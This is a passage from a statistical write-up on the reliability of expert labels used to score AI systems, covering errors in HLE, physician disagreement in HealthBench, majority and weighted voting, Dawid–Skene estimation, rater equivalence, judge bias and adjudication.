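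HLE's makers then ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions and reported about 18%. The two groups counted different things:

| Check | Questions | What counts against an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published evidence contradicts it | 29% |
| HLE's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers find a problem, after hearing from the author | About 18% |
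| HLE's makers, stricter rule | The same | One expert dissents | 25% |
| HLE's makers | Whole public set | Auditors, organisers and authors agree on a fault | 15.4% |

Changing the rule closes seven points of the 11-point gap between the two groups. The other four could be due to chance, since FutureHouse's margin of error alone is nearly that large, or to the somewhat different questions.

Each rule has a weakness. A lone reviewer can be wrong, and HLE's makers say that in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that others had missed. They add that some questions draw on contributors' unpublished experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, which outside reviewers didn't always realise. These are fair points, but consulting question authors gives a say to people who want their questions kept. An answer that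 nobody outside one laboratory can confirm is also a poor reference label, even if it is true.

In their revision, Zhai and colleagues could confirm only 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to chemistry and biology. Experts and several AI models first checked each question and answer. Two expert teams then separately proposed repairs to the faulty ones, and another group of experts decided between the proposals.

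Zhai and colleagues confirmed 668 questions, but others may also have been sound. They required positive evidence before confirming a question, and many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. They also limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a question in the humanities could remain unresolved just because it was hard to verify.

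The test results allow a better estimate of how many revisions mattered. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the text-only questions whose wording or official answer had changed, and by 10 points on the text-only set as a whole. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%. Some of those changes only affected notation, but the 689 questions that the revision left unresolved probably contain more errors.

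Most defects in the answers were plain errors. Incorrect answers made up 97% of answer defects in biology and medicine, and at least 69% in every subject studied. For example, a computer science question asked for the rate at which a model would accept words proposed by an identical copy of itself. The official answer was "less than 1", because graphics hardware introduces small numerical differences. In theory the rate is exactly 1. The defect could have been considered a matter of wording, but Zhai and colleagues classed it as an incorrect answer because the question was about the algorithm.

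HLE also offers a test of Rein's claim that a flawed benchmark can still be useful. The seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results table finished in the same order before and after the repairs, apart from a tie that the repairs broke, but the gaps between them changed. On the repaired questions, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 4.6 points before the repairs and trailed it by 3.6 points afterwards. So the original benchmark was good enough to rank all seven models overall, but it was misleading about which of these two models was better on a quarter of the questions.

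AI models helped to check and repair the questions, which is one reason for caution. If the experts sometimes accepted a wrong answer because several models agreed on it, models that make the same mistake would now be marked correct. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index of model ability with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

### What explains disagreement in HealthBench

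Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 HealthBench physicians on whether an AI's reply met a criterion, such as asking for information it needed. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of a question, a reply and a criterion.

To find out why the physicians split on 22.5% of these cases, the researchers coded each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0, and divided the variance of these labels into three parts:

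| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician gave the label | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The small share for physicians means few were generally strict or lenient. The square root of 0.0043 is about 0.07, so a typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts was around seven percentage points from the average. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

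This doesn't rule out different standards, because a physician could be strict about emergencies and relaxed about tone. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for such differences, the differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% first attributed to the criterion. Physicians' standards on particular criteria therefore seem to matter more than their general strictness, though both effects are small compared with the unexplained share.

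The 81.8% left over in Borgohain and Mariathas's model includes differences between cases as well as disagreement among physicians, because the model has no term for the case itself. If every physician agrees that one reply plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, the difference between the two replies still counts toward the 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas nevertheless interpret this share as noise in the physicians' judgments.

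A rough calculation separates the physicians' disagreement about the same case from the differences they agreed existed between replies. For labels of 0 and 1, the variance within a case is on average half the rate at which pairs of graders disagree. Pairs disagreed about 22% of the time, so the variance within a case is about 0.11, or around 60% of the total variance of 0.18. After subtracting the effect of some physicians being stricter than others in general, disagreement about the same case accounts for a little under 60 of the 81.8 points. The other 23 or so come from the agreed differences between replies.

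### Missing context and medical uncertainty

HealthBench also includes a smaller set of cases in which a separate group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty in each question. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often graders disagreed:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Graders disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
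| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Compared with cases where there was no uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.82 to 1.25).

The physicians were grading replies, not answering the medical questions themselves, so they can agree that a reply should admit the evidence is mixed, and agree on whether it does. If they had to say which of two treatments works better, disagreement in the field would probably matter more. The result is encouraging for experimenters who can turn an unsettled question into one about how well an answer reflects the evidence, but it doesn't show that experts agree on unsettled questions.

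Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, if adding context and clarifying the phrasing lowered disagreement on the poor questions from 28.0% to 13.2%, disagreement across all these cases would fall by nearly a third, from about 19% to 13%. This assumes that the poor questions caused the extra disagreement. Some of it may come from the criteria, since disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about hedging to 30% for those about seeking context.

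### Why two graders per case are too few

Most of the disagreement in HealthBench remains unexplained, and the data can't show how much of it would disappear with more experts per case. Almost all cases (94.1%) have exactly two graders, so there is no majority when they disagree. Nine in ten physicians might side with the first grader, or the profession might be evenly divided.

Two hypothetical populations of cases show how much this matters. In the first, 87% of physicians would agree on the verdict in each case, and the other 13% would dissent. In the second, physicians would be evenly divided on 45% of the cases and unanimous on the rest.

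| | A clear majority on every case | Evenly divided on 45% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders disagree | 23% of cases | 23% of cases |
| Five graders split three to two | 13% | 28% |
| Would more graders settle the label? | Yes, nearly always | Not on the divided cases |

With two graders per case, the populations produce the same disagreement rate, and they can also produce the same numbers of cases where both graders say "met" and where both say "not met". Collecting more cases with two graders each would not distinguish the populations, but a few hundred cases with five graders each probably would.

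No physician graded the same case twice, so the leftover disagreement combines lasting differences of opinion with verdicts that a physician might reverse the following week. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such reversals could account for 20–40% of the leftover share, citing a study in which pathologists repeated their earlier diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline abnormality of the cells. Their estimate is a guess based on another field, and borderline biopsies are unusually difficult. Researchers could check it fairly cheaply by showing physicians some of the same cases again after a few weeks.

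## Combining expert labels by majority and weighted votes

When one expert's labels aren't reliable enough, the usual remedy is to ask several experts and use the majority answer. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. Suppose each expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly with the same probability *p*, and the experts err independently. Adding experts then makes the majority more accurate if *p* is above one half, with accuracy approaching 100% as the panel grows, but less accurate if *p* is below one half.

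Take the two experts from earlier, who agree on 80% of questions and are each right on about 88.7% of them. If a third joins them, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.698 + 0.267 = 0.965

With five experts, the majority is right with probability 0.988. The two added votes change the result only if the first three experts split two to one and both new experts side with the minority. In 1,000 questions, the added votes correct about 27 wrong majorities and overturn about 3 right ones.

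An experimenter can get three-vote majority labels without having three experts answer every question. If the first two experts agree, a third can't change the majority, so the third only needs to answer the one question in five on which the first two differ. This takes an average of 2.2 answers per question. The third expert shouldn't see the first two answers, or the votes may no longer be independent.

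### How shared errors limit the majority

Now suppose each expert is still 88.7% accurate overall, but they all make the same mistake on 5% of the questions, perhaps because a standard textbook is wrong, and err independently on the rest. The correlation between two experts' errors is then about 0.41, close to the average of 0.39 measured for the AI judges described earlier.

| Experts voting | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, 5% of errors shared by all |
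|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 94.7% |
| 7 | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 95.0% |

The 5% is a share of all questions. Going from one expert to three still helps a lot, but adding more experts after that brings almost no further improvement.

The accuracy of a very large panel under majority vote is the share of questions on which most of the profession would give the right answer. This can be lower than the accuracy of a single expert. Suppose experts are 90% accurate on two-fifths of the questions and 40% accurate on the rest, where the obvious answer is usually wrong. A single expert is right 60% of the time, but a very large panel is right only on the first group, which is 40% of the questions.

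Experts can share errors even if they never talk to each other. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors often share a body of evidence, and that many expert panels do too. If ten specialists read the same misleading trial report, asking ten more to read it will better show how specialists interpret the report, but not what happened in the trial.

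Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. Training is one plausible source, since shared textbooks make specialists accurate but also give them the same misconceptions.

### Giving better experts more weight

Simple majorities also waste information when some experts are better than others. Take a panel in which expert A is 95% accurate and experts B and C are 70% accurate, with independent errors. The majority is right if A is right and at least one of the others is too, or if A is wrong and both others are right:

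0.95 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.05 × 0.7² = 0.889

So the panel is right 89% of the time, and the experimenter would have done better to ask only A.

The best weights follow from the probability of the votes. If the true answer is "yes", each expert says "yes" with probability *p* and "no" with probability 1 − *p*, and because the experts err independently, these probabilities multiply. If the true answer is "no", the two probabilities swap places. Suppose "yes" and "no" were equally likely before anyone voted. Dividing the probability of the votes under "yes" by their probability under "no" then gives the odds that the answer is "yes". Each "yes" vote multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each "no" vote divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, in which each vote counts for or against "yes" with weight

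*w* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The label is "yes" if the sum is positive. No other rule can do better, because this one picks the more probable answer for every possible set of votes. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Berend and Kontorovich credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush, who studied the problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982).

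Expert A's weight is log(19), or 2.94 with natural logarithms. B and C each have a weight of 0.85, for a combined weight of 1.69, so they can never outvote A, and the weighted panel is right 95% of the time. When B and C both disagree with A, A is right 78% of the time.

Four 70%-accurate experts would all have to agree to outvote A in a weighted vote. A weighted panel of A and four such experts is right 95.4% of the time, so the four add less than half a percentage point to A's accuracy. A simple majority of the same five is right only 90.3% of the time. Experimenters who already have one excellent expert should probably spend their money on more of that person's time.

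An expert who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. If one answer is more common than the other, its log-odds go into the sum like an extra vote. For example, if 77% of the correct answers are "yes", that base rate adds as much to the sum as a "yes" from an expert who is 77% accurate.

Berend and Kontorovich note that the base rate is easy to estimate, so independence is the only truly restrictive assumption. If B and C always gave the same answer because they had the same teacher, their votes should count as one, but the formula would count both.

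### Weights from known-answer items

To use these weights, an experimenter must know each expert's accuracy. One way to measure it is to count how many known-answer items each expert gets right.

Weights calculated directly from those counts can be badly wrong when the counts are small. An expert with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of answering all 20 of 20 questions correctly. The estimated accuracy is then 100%, the weight is infinite, and no number of colleagues can outvote that expert. A simple fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every expert's record, so that 20 out of 20 counts as 21 out of 22.

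For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight is never infinite, but it underweights a highly accurate expert. If A had three 70%-accurate colleagues instead of two, A's weight would be 0.45 against their combined 0.60. The three could then outvote A when they all disagreed with A, even though A would be right in about 60% of those cases.

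Weights don't need to be very accurate, though. If B and C are at 70%, any estimate for A above about 84% produces the same labels.

Roger Cooke's classical model is probably the best-known use of known-answer items. It combines experts' estimates of uncertain quantities, such as next year's inflation rate. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, usually chosen to give a 90% chance that the truth falls between the low and the high. The experts do the same for a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows. An expert's weight is the product of two scores, one for how well the stated probabilities match the outcomes and one for how narrow the ranges are. Experts whose first score is below a cutoff get no weight. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth on only 10 of 20 seed questions, where about 18 would be expected, will have almost no influence.

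Researchers can also use known answers to exclude unreliable workers. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) collected 496,377 judgments from 933 medical crowd workers about faults in a set of skin photographs, such as a clearly wrong diagnosis. They used a few hundred gold-standard samples per task to give workers feedback and filter out inattentive or adversarial workers. They then combined the remaining votes with a statistical model, and experts reviewed a subsample.

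Three dermatologists provided the gold standard for wrong diagnoses, and cases on which the experts were unanimous provided it for the other faults. This is a reasonable way to catch people who aren't paying attention, but it is less suitable for weighting experts. Unanimous cases are probably easy, and a crowd worker who shares the dermatologists' mistakes would seem more accurate than one who doesn't. Known-answer items for weighting should ideally be as hard as the ordinary questions and have answers from a source other than expert opinion.

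### Weights from the votes alone

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each expert's error rates without knowing the true answers. Their example was patient records, where several people may note the same fact about a patient and the true answer is unknown. The method alternates between estimating the true answers from the experts' labels and estimating each expert's error rates from those estimated answers.

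Suppose A, B and C answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the experimenter doesn't know how good any of them is. Their votes fall out like this:

| Votes | Questions |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 |
| B and C outvote A | 11 |
| A and C outvote B | 21 |
| A and B outvote C | 21 |

The algorithm starts by taking the majority answer as correct on every question. A disagrees with the majority on 11 questions, so A's first estimated accuracy is 89%. B and C each disagree on 21, so theirs is 79%.

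It then uses these accuracies to calculate how likely each label is to be right, multiplying the odds as before. Where B and C outvote A, the odds in favour of B and C are (0.79/0.21)² ÷ (0.89/0.11), or 1.75 to 1. So A has a 36% chance of being right on each of those 11 questions, whereas majority voting put that chance at zero.

Next the algorithm re-estimates the accuracies, crediting each answer by the probability that it is correct. On each of the 11 questions, A now gets credit for 0.36 of a correct answer, and B and C get 0.64 each. The algorithm then uses the new accuracies to update the label probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

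| | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and C | Chance that A is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| After 1 round | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| After 3 rounds | 89% | 73% | 53% |
| After 10 rounds | 91% | 72% | 62% |
| At the end | 95% | 70% | 78% |

I made up the counts to match what experts with accuracies of 95%, 70% and 70% would produce on average, and the algorithm recovers those accuracies exactly. It takes dozens of rounds, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of their procedure as "slow but sure". The earlier calculation from three agreement rates gives the same accuracies, because it also assumes independent errors.

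This example uses one accuracy per expert, a simplification called the one-coin model. The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can represent an expert who is good at recognising true claims but bad at recognising false ones. With four answer options, it estimates 12 numbers per expert. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full method often overfits small datasets, so the one-coin model is probably safer for a panel that has answered only a hundred questions.

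Dawid–Skene can improve labels a lot when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 annotators, two of them adversarial. With three annotators per item, majority vote was right 81.2% of the time and Dawid–Skene 88.2%. With seven, the figures were 91.0% and 97.0%. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. This smaller advantage is probably the better guide for a panel of specialists, who may vary in skill but don't usually mislabel items on purpose.

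### How the algorithm can trust the wrong experts

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model as independence given the true label, meaning that once you know the correct answer, one expert's vote doesn't help you predict another's. Under that assumption, experts who keep agreeing must be accurate, because independent mistakes would have made them disagree.

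Suppose three of five experts belong to the same school of thought and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. The other two are independent and 90% accurate. The three always form the majority, so the algorithm's first estimate of their accuracy is 100%. Its estimate for each of the other two is how often they agree with the three, which is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. These estimates never change, because an expert with an estimated accuracy of 100% can't be outvoted, so the algorithm permanently ranks the less accurate experts above the more accurate ones.

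A better starting guess wouldn't solve this. Three independent experts who were each 70% accurate would disagree on 63% of questions, but these three never disagree. The model therefore fits the votes better when it assumes the experts are nearly perfect than when it assumes their true accuracy.

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) tested the related risk that inaccurate annotators might outnumber accurate ones. A high proportion of inaccurate annotators harmed the weights, although the paper had speculated that the problem would be milder for tasks with many possible answers. In those tasks, unreliable annotators were expected to give different wrong answers instead of forming a false consensus. Annotators who share a misconception tend to give the same wrong answer, so they could do more damage.

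Known-answer items help here too, because the experimenter can fix their labels and let the algorithm estimate the rest. In the example, 50 such items would show the school getting about 35 right and the other two experts about 45 each.

If the decomposition scheme were added as another voter, its votes would help determine the labels used to score it, even if it were as accurate as the experts. Suppose two experts, each 80% accurate, vote together with a scheme that guesses at random. The scheme is outvoted only when both experts agree against it, which happens 34% of the time, so its score is 66% instead of 50%.

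Adding several schemes built from the same language model is worse, because they could act like the school of thought in the example. A Dawid–Skene algorithm might then rate these schemes as the most skilled panel members and give lower ratings to the experts who disagree with them.

Gröger and colleagues raise a similar objection to datasets that people cleaned with the help of existing tools. They say that an unbiased comparison of cleaning tools on such data is "virtually impossible". They had used an image model to suggest pairs of near-duplicate photographs, so they checked whether this favoured tools similar to that model. Adding 17 pairs that another model had found barely changed the score of the tool they were worried about. Experimenters who can't keep a model out of the labelling process should run a similar check.

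### Scoring against one rater at a time

Resnick and colleagues question whether experimenters should combine labels at all. Their advice depends on whether each question has a correct answer apart from what the raters think (objectivity) and whether every error is equally serious, however obvious the right answer was (which they call equanimity). A missed tumour harms a patient equally whether 60% or 90% of radiologists would have spotted it, but the hospital may care about the difference because missing an obvious tumour could bring a lawsuit.

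If either condition fails, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the system against each rater separately and averaging the scores. Suppose 60% of designers prefer a new checkout page to the old one. A system that picks the new page agrees with a randomly chosen designer 60% of the time. Against the majority vote of three designers, it scores 65% on average, and its score approaches 100% as the panel grows, even though 40% of designers still disagree with its choice.

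Scoring against a majority vote can also change which scheme looks better. Suppose 90% of designers prefer the new version for 45 of 100 pages, and 60% prefer the old version for the other 55. A scheme that always picks the new version matches a random designer's preference 62.5% of the time, and one that always picks the old version matches it 37.5% of the time. Against the majority vote of a very large panel, the first scheme would score 45% and the second 55%.

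Extra raters are still useful under this approach because averaging over them reduces random variation in the score. But the score can't reach 100% if raters disagree. In the first example, no scheme could score above 60%, so it helps to know how well people do on the same test.

If both conditions hold, the right target is the true answer, and Resnick and colleagues say no panel size is theoretically justified as a substitute. They urge experimenters to obtain true answers for at least a sample of questions. They also think it is uncommon for both conditions to hold, because objective facts usually become known eventually.

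This seems too optimistic about oversight experiments. A claim about drug trials has a correct answer, and the experimenter may well want to count all errors equally, but settling the claim takes hours of paid reading. The experimenter can still pay to settle a sample of claims, which is probably worth more than a larger panel.

### How many raters a system is worth

Resnick and colleagues propose measuring a system by its "rater equivalence", the smallest panel of people whose combined judgment does at least as well as the system. To calculate it, they set aside one rater's labels, form simulated panels of one, two, three and more from the remaining raters, and combine each panel's votes into a probability. They then score the system and the panels against the labels they set aside. They repeat the process with many different splits of the raters.

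The result can be a fraction. An equivalence of 1.96 means the system does as well as having two people label 96% of the items and one person label the rest.

| System | What it predicts | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's classifier, after recalibration | Whether people see a Wikipedia comment as a personal attack | 7.63 |
| The same classifier, raw output | The same | 4.24 |
| Reddit's net votes | Which of two images people prefer | 2.39 |
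| CredBank's classifier | Whether people find a news event credible | 0.48 |

Most of the Reddit images had hundreds or thousands of votes, yet those votes were a poorer guide to people's preferences than asking three people. CredBank's classifier is less informative than one person's judgment, which its published precision and recall of 50–75% might not have suggested.

The equivalence figure depends on how well the simulated panel combines its votes. When Resnick and colleagues used raw vote shares as probabilities, the figure for Reddit rose from 2.39 to 11.41. Vote shares from a panel of one or two people are often 0 or 100 percent, and the scoring rule penalizes such certain predictions heavily when they are wrong. Combining human votes poorly therefore makes the system look better.

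For questions of fact, a scheme that shares the experts' misconceptions could be "worth" ten experts and still be wrong wherever they are.

### Why no panel size is safe

Resnick and colleagues prove that no finite panel guarantees the true score. If raters sometimes err, any finite panel will occasionally choose the wrong answer, and a perfect system will then lose a point. The gap can be large in practice. The 99%-accurate classifier mentioned earlier scores 74% against one typical rater and would still score only 88% against the majority of five.

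They also show that a three-person panel can put two systems in the wrong order when a single rater gets it right. Their example has three kinds of questions:

| | Share of questions | Raters giving the correct answer | System 1 accuracy | System 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "yes" | 20% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| Clear "no" | 40% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Borderline "yes" | 40% | 54% | 80% | 50% |

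System 1 has an overall true accuracy of 74%, compared with 64% for System 2. Its measured accuracy is slightly higher than System 2's when scored against a single rater's labels (61.52% to 61.44%) but slightly lower when scored against the majority vote of three raters (63.14% to 63.31%).

A majority vote of three raters raises label accuracy from 90% to 97% on the clear "no" questions, where System 2 is better, but only from 54% to 56% on the borderline questions, where System 1 has its largest lead. The measured scores therefore reflect more of System 2's advantage but hardly any more of System 1's. By my calculation, a vote of five would still rank the two systems in the wrong order, and a vote of seven would rank them correctly.

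The reversal is too small to matter much. No realistic experiment could detect a lead of 0.08 points, so the single rater hasn't identified the better system either. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that the score differences in their examples are small, and that a similar reversal under another scoring rule occurs only in a narrow range of conditions. It is more worrying that a true lead of ten points almost disappears under both methods, because much of that lead comes from questions on which raters are nearly evenly split. Those may well be the questions for which people most want help from a decomposition scheme.

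### More experts or more questions

With a fixed budget, an experimenter can buy several labels for each question or one label for each of more questions. If errors are independent and labels are the only cost, the second option gives a better comparison of two schemes. By the earlier formula, single labels from experts who are 88.7% accurate require 1.67 times as many questions as perfect labels. Majority labels from three such experts require only 1.16 times as many questions, but each question needs three labels, so the total number of labels is more than twice that for single labeling.

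Each question also costs money to write and to run through both schemes. If that comes to more than the price of about three and a half expert answers, using three votes per question becomes the cheaper option.

The calculation changes when a judge consistently favours one system. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed about 350,000 judgments in which AI models scored the answers of other AI systems, and separated the sources of error. In simplified form, with *n* questions and *k* judges, the error variance of a system's average score is

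*S*/*n* + *J*/*k* + *R*/(*nk*)

where *S* reflects systems doing unusually well on particular questions, *J* reflects judges favouring particular systems, and *R* is everything else. More questions shrink the first and last terms but not the middle one. With a single judge, *J* remains in full however many questions there are.

Anand measures reliability as the variance from real differences between systems, divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, two judges on 30 questions reached a reliability of 0.75. One judge needed 77 questions to match them, so using two judges reduced the number of judgments only modestly, from 77 to 60. Reaching 0.78 took either three judges on 30 questions or one judge on 209, and no number of questions would have brought a single judge to 0.80.

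All of these judges were models. Anand claims that the limit "binds human raters equally", and the formula does apply to any kind of judge, but the size of *J* can differ between them. In an older study of summaries, *J* was 0.34 times the variance between systems for experts, 0.67 times for crowd workers and 0.07 to 0.13 times for AI judges. The expert figure implies a maximum reliability of about 0.75 for a single expert. Anand cautions that the comparison covers one aspect of one dated task and probably makes the AI judges look better than they are, so the figure of 77 questions shouldn't be applied to people.

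The limit also depends on what judges are asked to do. When they chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit for a single judge rose to 0.986, although that test covered only 11 systems. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so experimenters using this method should show each pair in both orders.

In a decomposition experiment with labels fixed in advance, no expert can favour one scheme over another. A scheme can still gain an unfair advantage by sharing an expert's misconceptions. If that expert labels all 1,000 questions, the scheme gains on every question the misconceptions affect, and adding another 1,000 labelled by the same expert won't reveal the problem.

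Experimenters can reduce this risk without buying more labels by dividing the questions at random among ten experts. Each expert's peculiarities then affect only a tenth of the score. A few dozen questions should go to two or more experts to provide some data on agreement. Neither step corrects a mistake that all ten experts make.

If there is money for extra labels later, they should go to the items where they are most likely to change the result. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. The aim was to predict how those people's answers divided, starting from an AI's prediction and at most ten labels per pair. Sending extra labels to the pairs that looked most uncertain removed 8.2 units of error. Sending them to the pairs where the model had the least information about people's answers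 removed 15.0. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which is statistically about as good and much easier.

Uncertainty was a poor guide to where to add labels because it was often high where people really disagreed, and more labels don't resolve that disagreement. On a question of fact, though, a split between two experts may just mean that one of them made a mistake, so a third vote is worth getting. If the fourth and fifth votes also split, the experimenter should probably stop collecting votes and find out why the experts disagree.

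## Settling disagreements by adjudication

When extra votes don't resolve a split between experts, someone has to look at the reasons for it. Adjudication is a second review of disputed labels, and researchers usually do it in one of three ways.

The simplest form of adjudication is to have two experts label each question separately and let a third, usually more senior, decide wherever they differ. For *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems that involve several images, a senior expert read the full history of each disputed item, then kept the original annotation, adopted the reviewer's revision or rewrote the item.

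A tie-breaker corrects slips that only one of the first two experts made. The two experts from earlier, who are each 88.7% accurate and err independently, are both wrong on 1.3% of questions, so a tie-breaker who never erred would raise label accuracy to 98.7%. But if the two make the same mistake on 5% of questions, those questions never reach the tie-breaker, and the limit is 94.6%. The misconceptions of the senior expert who breaks ties also enter the labels unchecked.

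The second way is for a panel of experts to label everything independently and then discuss the disputed questions until they agree. Discussion lets one expert point out something the others overlooked, and it reveals when they interpreted the question differently. It can also produce a false consensus. In a pilot for the DeepFact study, Huang and colleagues found that second annotators whose expertise was slightly off-topic often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Experimenters should therefore record each expert's answer before the discussion starts.

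In the third procedure, a reviewer compares a written case, with evidence, for each answer. This helps most when the experts disagree because one hasn't seen a relevant paper. The evidence should include that paper, so the reviewer doesn't have to find it. But the reviewer may anchor on the case they read first or prefer the better-written one.

### Adjudicated eye scans

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with discussion as ways to settle disagreements about photographs of the retina. Doctors grade diabetic damage to the retina in five steps, from none to proliferative, the most severe. Three retina specialists graded the photographs separately, then discussed each one they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. The table covers 1,813 gradable images and uses that consensus as the correct grade.

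| | Moderate or worse disease detected | Other images correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Each specialist alone | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Majority of the three | 88.1% | 99.4% |

The majority missed 25 of the 210 images with moderate or worse disease, and saw no disease in 22 of them. In such cases, one specialist had presumably noticed something and persuaded the other two. Overall, discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 images and made it more severe on 97 of them.

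This pattern makes sense if the usual mistake is overlooking something small, because people will usually accept that a spot is there once someone points to it. A separate group of three ophthalmologists also graded the images, and their majority differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 images. Missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) explained 36% of these differences. Another 20% came from image artefacts, such as dust on the lens.

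Other disputes were about definitions. The standard scale didn't make clear whether some images with many haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease, so the specialists agreed on more precise boundaries. They also discovered that some of them had been using a different rule for referring patients with swelling at the centre of the retina, so they reassessed every image that might show this swelling. This was the right response, because the wrong rule could also have affected images on which they had agreed.

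The same three people produced both the individual grades and the consensus, which weakens these figures. If all three missed a lesion, they had no reason to discuss the image. One specialist's original grades were also closer to the consensus than the others' (a weighted kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.80 and 0.82). The data can't show whether that specialist was more accurate or just more persuasive.

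Krause and colleagues found an improvement with adjudicated labels that was barely visible with majority labels. They trained an AI model to grade the photographs and tested whether higher-resolution images helped it detect mild or worse disease. Their measure was AUC, the probability that the model ranks a diseased image above a healthy one. Higher resolution raised the AUC by less than 1% when the model was scored against the majority labels, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated labels.

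A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less at the lowest resolution, but fills about seven at the highest. The majority had graded 58 of the 125 images with mild disease as healthy, so a model that learned to detect microaneurysms would often have been marked wrong for it. Some of the gain may instead have come from the model learning the specialists' refined definitions, because the researchers tuned it on other adjudicated images.

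Adjudicators don't always agree with each other. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They sent 834 passages to adjudicators, mostly because the first annotators had disagreed or an AI judge had flagged an error the annotators had missed. When two medical experts adjudicated the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time, while pairs of professional fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

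The medical experts found errors in about 84% of the passages, including 173 of the 242 in which the AI judge had found none. The first annotators and the AI judge may both have missed many errors, but adjudicators who see only suspicious passages may also come to expect errors.

### Reviewing only the disputes

An experimenter who suspects bad labels will naturally start by reviewing the questions on which the scheme and the labels differ. Reviewing only those questions, which medical statisticians call discrepant analysis, biases the score even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

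Suppose a scheme and a set of labels are each right on 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and 60 of their errors are shared. A perfect reviewer then settles the 80 disputes:

| | Questions | Match before review? | Match after review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 860 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the scheme right | 40 | No | Yes |
| Only the label right | 40 | No | No |
| Both wrong | 60 | Yes | Yes |
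| Measured accuracy | | 92% | 96% |

The scheme's true accuracy is still 90%. The review raised the accuracy of the labels to 94%, but it also increased the score's overestimate from two points to six, because it corrected every label error that had counted against the scheme and none that had counted in its favour.

As before, *a* is the true accuracy and *x* is the share of questions on which the scheme matches a wrong label. A perfect review of the disputes always produces a score of *a* + *x*. If the errors in the example were independent, *x* would be only 1%, and the review would move the score from 82% to 91%, much closer to the true 90%. The review brings the score closer to the truth if the scheme repeats fewer than a third of the label errors, and moves the score further away if the scheme repeats more. The experimenter usually doesn't know what share of the label errors the scheme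 repeats.

The score also can't fall, because the review can turn a mismatch into a match but never the reverse. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, points out in its guidance that even deciding disputes by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. In the example, flipping a coin for each of the 80 disputes would settle about 40 in the scheme's favor and give it a score of 96%, the same score it gets with the perfect reviewer.

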